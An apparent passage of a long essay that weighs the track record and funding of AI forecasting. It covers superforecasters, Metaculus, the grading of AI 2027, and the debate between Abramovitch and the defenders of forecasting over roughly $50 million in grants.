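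He mentions one exception, uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people do a task. Forecasts of their results have tended to be too high. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed AI tools. Economists had predicted that the tools would cut their time by 39%, and machine-learning experts by 38%. People may tend to underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its usefulness, though one trial with the tools of early 2025 can't establish that.

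In April and May 2026, LEAP asked when AI would do better than a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century. In 2022, superforecasters had expected much slower progress than experts. They may have learned from their misses, but the 2022 and LEAP expert groups also differ, since LEAP's includes many economists and policy people. Both dates are well after November 2030, the Metaculus crowd's forecast for general AI under its own definition.

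### Forecasters who follow AI closely

Metaculus users have more interest in AI than the average superforecaster, but the crowd has done much worse on AI than on other subjects. How much this proves depends on how many of the site's 199 AI questions had settled by March 2023, when the record was analysed. Suppose 50 had, and a perfectly calibrated crowd said either 80% or 20% on each. It scores 0.04 on a question four times out of five and 0.64 the rest of the time, for an average Brier score of 0.16. The standard deviation on one question is

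$$0.6 \times \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.24,$$

and for the average of 50 questions it is $0.24/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.034$. A score anywhere from 0.13 to 0.19 would be unremarkable. Real AI questions share assumptions about the pace of progress, so luck plays a larger part than this.

The site's paid Pro Forecasters seem to lean in the opposite direction from superforecasters. A commenter under Abramovitch's post, who appeared to be one of them, said that the Pros chosen for AI questions were much more bullish, that some worked in the field, and that he more often erred on AI by expecting things too soon. He admitted this wasn't a head-to-head test.

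Sage's AI Digest runs a cheaper test, in which hundreds of people each year forecast the coming year's benchmark scores and other measures, such as AI companies' revenue. Longterm Wiki's *Sage — AI 2025 Forecasting Questions* (2026) records that Open Philanthropy paid $7,275 towards the first set of questions. One of the organisers said in the April discussion that he had logged 18 hours on the 2026 edition, and guessed that his helpers had spent another 20 to 60 in total.

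Revenue in 2025 grew faster than the respondents had predicted. This goes against the common belief that people underrate benchmark scores and overrate real-world effects, though the organiser called it a single, narrow data point. Anson Ho of Epoch, who analysed the results, found that people who expected AGI before 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Ajeya Cotra came second and third, and some readers took this as a reason to listen to them. The organiser pays attention to both, but almost entirely for other reasons, since the survey had few questions.

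The early and late camps scored about the same. This is useful to know but disappointing, because a year of results, at least on these questions, couldn't show which camp understood AI better. Lifland had run into the same difficulty when he looked for near-term events that people with opposite timelines would predict differently.

### AI 2027 against 2025

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It estimated that measurable progress during 2025 had been very roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and judged that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, *AI 2027* had coding agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by the middle of 2025. The best published scores that August were about 75%.

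The figure is easiest to understand as a delay. In the scenario, which came out in April 2025, most of the people at the leading AI company can no longer contribute usefully by June 2027, 26 months later. At 65% of the pace that would take

$$\frac{26}{0.65} = 40 \text{ months},$$

which is August 2028. The calculation assumes that the shortfall stays constant, and the scenario itself gives a reason to doubt that. Its AI systems speed up AI research, so a lag early on could grow if the speed-up is weaker than the authors thought, or shrink if the speed-up merely starts late.

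Forecasters who grade themselves also choose what to measure and how to average it, and the 65% figure here combines several different measures. But these forecasters published a number that went against them, and their error is small compared with the tournament's. Events took about one and a half times as long as *AI 2027* predicted, whereas superforecasters expected the Olympiad medal to take more than four times as long as it did.

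Abramovitch gave the scenario less credit because he thought its predictions before the end of 2026 were too obvious to count and many of the later ones would fail even with twice the time. The scenario has robots filling a large part of the oceans by early 2030, and he offered to bet that they would not occupy a fifth of them by the end of 2032. He expected that when the later predictions failed, AI safety advocates would look like the boy who cried wolf.

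Lifland said he was quite worried about that too, but very unsure how much it would matter. He guessed that many people would still give the authors some credit if the milestone set for June 2027 arrived in 2030. Readers had told the group that they took such scenarios more seriously because events had turned out closer to *AI 2027* than they had expected. This shows that the scenario was persuasive, but its main claim could still be wrong even if events resembled it more than sceptics expected.

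### Why Lifland prefers long analysis

Lifland has the kind of record that the rationalists asked for, but he has largely stopped doing the kind of forecasting that earned it. In his reply to Abramovitch, he distinguished "Tetlockian" forecasting, in which many people each spend a little time on a well-defined question, from work such as *AI 2027* or Open Philanthropy's long reports, in which a few people think hard about one subject. He said that most of the value of Tetlockian forecasting is in the resulting number, while the second kind of work is valuable mostly for the new ways of looking at a subject that it produces. He was much more excited about the second kind, which he said was why he had changed jobs.

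He has given reasons over several years. He doesn't think superforecasters have a special gift, and has guessed that between 30% and 60% of people employed full-time in AI safety could earn the title if they tried. He also thinks expertise matters more as questions get more specialised and complicated. Nobody would ask a superforecaster for the best move in a chess game. Deciding whether to fund an organisation also requires forecasting what the money will achieve, and most people would expect an experienced grantmaker to do this better than a superforecaster. He isn't sure where long-range AI questions fall between chess and geopolitics.

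The tournament supports Lifland up to a point, since specialists did better than superforecasters on all four AI questions. But the specialists were badly wrong too, and a long report can be confidently wrong in ways that scoring won't reveal for years. A detailed story also tends to make its events seem more likely than they are, which was probably part of the problem on PredictionBook. Lifland accepts that short questions could become quite useful as AGI gets closer, because forecasters will have better trends to work from and won't need such long chains of reasoning.

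People on the other side of the argument have moved closer to his view. Rosenberg thinks forecasts work best alongside in-depth research that explains them, ideally from several experts who disagree, but complains that such research often doesn't exist. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the point about AI companies. DeepMind hired forecasters from the Swift Centre, and OpenAI hired some before releasing GPT-4. The essay argues that these forecasters probably had great discussions, but that very little of their reasoning reached readers of the published results.

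### The case against paying for it

Abramovitch was the top-ranked trader on Manifold for about a year, and was still eighth in April 2026, two years after he stopped trading there. He had also made a mid-five-figure sum on Polymarket, a real-money site. He argued that forecasting mostly isn't useful, and pointed out that he would gain status if people thought it was.

He mainly complained that forecasters start with a tool and then look for problems to use it on, as blockchain enthusiasts do. He thought that effective altruists and rationalists kept funding forecasting because it had become part of their culture, like living in group houses. In his view it suited them perfectly, because they get to be right when others are wrong, and moving a prediction market from 57% to 53% feels like improving the world's beliefs. He estimated that forecasting had taken close to $100 million and thousands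 of person-years.

He contrasted this with the same movement's results elsewhere, including hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved by one malaria charity, and AI bills that passed or nearly did. He could find hardly any case of a forecast that led to a demonstrably better decision. He also argued that if forecasts were valuable, funders would be paying forecasters to answer important questions, but most of the money had gone to platforms and tools. When a reader asked whether a year of trading had taught him anything, he said he had been as reasonable at the start as at the end.

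His theory about culture is plausible, but his only evidence for it is the good fit. Funders can also have bad reasons for paying for something that works. The claims about money and results are easier to check.

### Checking the total

Grant records account for a little over half of the $100 million. The main donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), listed 31 forecasting grants worth more than $44 million by July 2025. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum put the forecasting fund's grants for all of 2025 at $15.9 million. The two figures overlap, because the $44 million should already include a $10.08 million grant from February 2025, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*. At most about $5.8 million can be new, so the total by the end of 2025 was around $50 million.

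*Forecasting is Not Overrated and It's Probably Funded Appropriately* (2026), a reply to Abramovitch, gives the same total of $50 million, spread over close to a decade. It describes this as $10 million a year, but the average is about $5 million. Abramovitch's figure was "10s of millions per year", which is more than the fund gave even in 2025.

Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $1,071,000 for a panel of AI experts (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*) and $358,850 for work on tests that would warn of dangerous AI (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute Tripwire Capability Evaluations*). Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark* records another $100,000. Effective Altruism Funds gave Metaculus about $300,000. Abramovitch thought Manifold had raised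 about $6 million, while a defender guessed $2 million, and not all of it was charitable. These sums bring the documented total to between $52 million and $58 million.

The other $40 million or so may have been spent, since the FTX Future Fund and private donors also paid for forecasting, but no one in the argument has given a complete list of their grants. The total also depends on what counts as forecasting. One commenter could get spending from AI-risk donors up to $10 million a year only by including projects like *AI 2027* and METR, which Abramovitch's critics see as different work. Abramovitch gave a figure of $125 million elsewhere in the discussion, and said he might add up the grants properly.

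Abramovitch's figures for individual organisations were also imprecise. He wrote that the Swift Centre had received millions, but its representative replied that it hadn't and that most of its income came from clients. Abramovitch said he had taken the totals from the donor's spreadsheets and promised a correction. He was more accurate about the Forecasting Research Institute, which he said had received tens of millions. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* records a further $6.3 million from December 2022, which brings the total with the grants above to about $17.9 million.

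Halving the total makes his claim less dramatic but does little to weaken his argument. He estimates that $5,000 can save a child's life, so $50 million could have saved about 10,000 children. Forecasting would have to do a great deal of good to match that.

### What the defenders can show

Rosenberg replied at length, first disclosing his interest as head of the institute. He said that its work had informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will add as its models become more dangerous, and that it had also advised senior US national security officials and helped research at American and British agencies. Most of the details are confidential. The public evidence is mainly citations, in the International AI Safety Report, the *New York Times* and elsewhere, and presentations to bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office.

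The 2022 tournament partly inspired Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better AI benchmarks, and the announcement cites the tournament. Participants had predicted that AI would soon reach top marks on most existing benchmarks, and their disagreements about risk turned out not to depend on those scores. But the institute that ran the tournament heard about this influence from Open Philanthropy, which pays for most of its work, and nobody has shown that the new benchmarks led to safer AI.

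Confidential advice is hard to evaluate. Abramovitch offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and change his mind if the cases were good enough. He also suggested that the institute estimate the value of each decision and how much its work had raised the chance of the better choice. Rosenberg has said that the institute shows such cases to its funders. Its private work may well be valuable, but it could also have done harm. A company that planned its safeguards around forecasters who expected AI to improve slowly could have ended up with weaker protection, which is a reasonable concern given the institute's own results. Rosenberg says that superforecasters and specialists have mostly agreed on the risks of biological and cyber attacks, though both groups could be wrong.

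He compared the institute with Our World in Data, which publishes statistics, and with think tanks, whose benefits are also spread too widely to measure easily. Abramovitch agreed that such benefits are hard to measure, but replied that one can at least count how often people use the work, and that having widespread benefits doesn't make forecasting better than other projects that have them too.

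Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave the most concrete example of a changed plan. He said he consults prediction markets every week. He said he had used their prices on nuclear war to set the threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, the community's conference centre in Berkeley, and to decide how many emergency bags to keep there. He had also built a website that would text its subscribers if the market probability of a nuclear launch rose above 90%.

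Such a price is probably too low, as another commenter pointed out, because traders can't enjoy their winnings if the war destroys everything. The commenter guessed that if a bomb destroyed a major city, there would be at least a 25% chance of wider collapse. Suppose the true chance of a bomb is 4%, and a winning bet on it is worthless a quarter of the time. Counting only the futures in which money still matters, the fair price is

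$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.04}{0.96 + 0.75 \times 0.04} \approx 3\%.$$

So someone who wants to leave at 4% should set the alarm at 3%. Habryka's plan is evidence that markets can save a careful person a lot of research. But the plan hasn't been tested in an evacuation, and it would need no charitable money if commercial sites ran the same markets. Abramovitch found the plan interesting but didn't change his mind.

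Others defended forecasting as a way to find talent. Joel Becker, once the top trader on Manifold, joined METR and worked on its uplift studies, and Lifland and Wildeford had the careers described earlier. Abramovitch suspected that such people would have done well anyway. He estimated that at most 25 people, and more likely 5 to 10, owed their roles to forecasting. One lawyer said he would never have worked with Epoch without his Metaculus record, and he went on to co-write its report on how fast robot production could grow. Even at 25 people, $50 million comes to $2 million each, so recruitment alone couldn't justify the spending.

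The economist Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform that collects forecasts of social science experiments, had better numbers than most. Researchers use such forecasts to decide how many people an experiment needs. In her team's working paper, averaging several people's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut what remained by about 60% again. Together that leaves

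$$0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$$

of the original error. Abramovitch had said that a funder could simply ask three smart people what they think. Vivalt answered that this is forecasting, and that we know a handful of opinions is nearly enough because researchers studied the question. Her evidence is about experiments, where results arrive soon and in large numbers, so it tells us less about AGI.

Claims about public debate were the weakest. One commenter credited prediction markets with teaching the news media not to announce 99% chances, as some had for Hillary Clinton in 2016. Another found that two market-based sites gave her 83% and 91% in October 2016, while the statistician Nate Silver's site gave her 68% on the eve of the vote, so the best forecast came from a model rather than a market. A third commenter had thought it 70% likely that markets changed history when Joe Biden left the 2024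 race. She lowered this to 42% after hearing that, according to a book about the episode, the main figures watched polls and ignored markets. Commercial markets have also done harm. Gamblers sent death threats to a journalist, Emanuel Fabian, because his accurate report of a missile strike went against their bets.

A superforecaster who makes grants at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on giving, gave the most balanced verdict. He agreed that effective altruists held forecasting in higher regard than the evidence justified, and he knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 63% than on one of 65%. But he thought it was too early to call the spending on forecasting a failure. When he looked into a grant to start a forecasting team at a security think tank, almost everyone he spoke to valued the process more than the numbers. The process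 required staff to write precise questions, state their disagreements openly and break their reasoning into parts. Aguirre said something similar about Metaculus.

### What funders did

The largest donor had begun to withdraw before Abramovitch posted. Open Philanthropy had long made its own staff forecast the results of their grants, and in early 2024 it made forecasting a separate cause area, with a team that had grown out of its work on AI governance. Two years later it asked for proposals to build AI systems that forecast or reason well, planning to spend $8 million to $10 million. On 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after applications closed, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* announced that the forecasting fund was winding down and that fewer projects than planned would get money. The fund has been inactive since 30 March.

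Neither announcement gives a reason for closing the fund, so the closure doesn't prove that Coefficient Giving came to agree with the critics. It still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for advanced AI. Abramovitch was glad to see the fund close, but expected Coefficient Giving to keep spending at least $5 million a year on forecasting in 2026 and 2027. One reader thought the change would improve the grants, because they would now have to compete with everything else in each fund. Rosenberg has accepted that comparison for his institute, which spends most of its money on AI projects.

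Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, so that an official could ask the exact question that matters and attach confidential documents. Abramovitch replied that nearly every field now claims AI will transform it, and that if AI systems are going to produce the forecasts, donors can relax and let them. Smaller groups have less time to wait for AI to make forecasting cheaper. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which built the estimation language Squiggle, has gone into maintenance mode. According to *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, it had struggled to raise money, and the two funders most interested in its kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund, both "closed fairly quickly".
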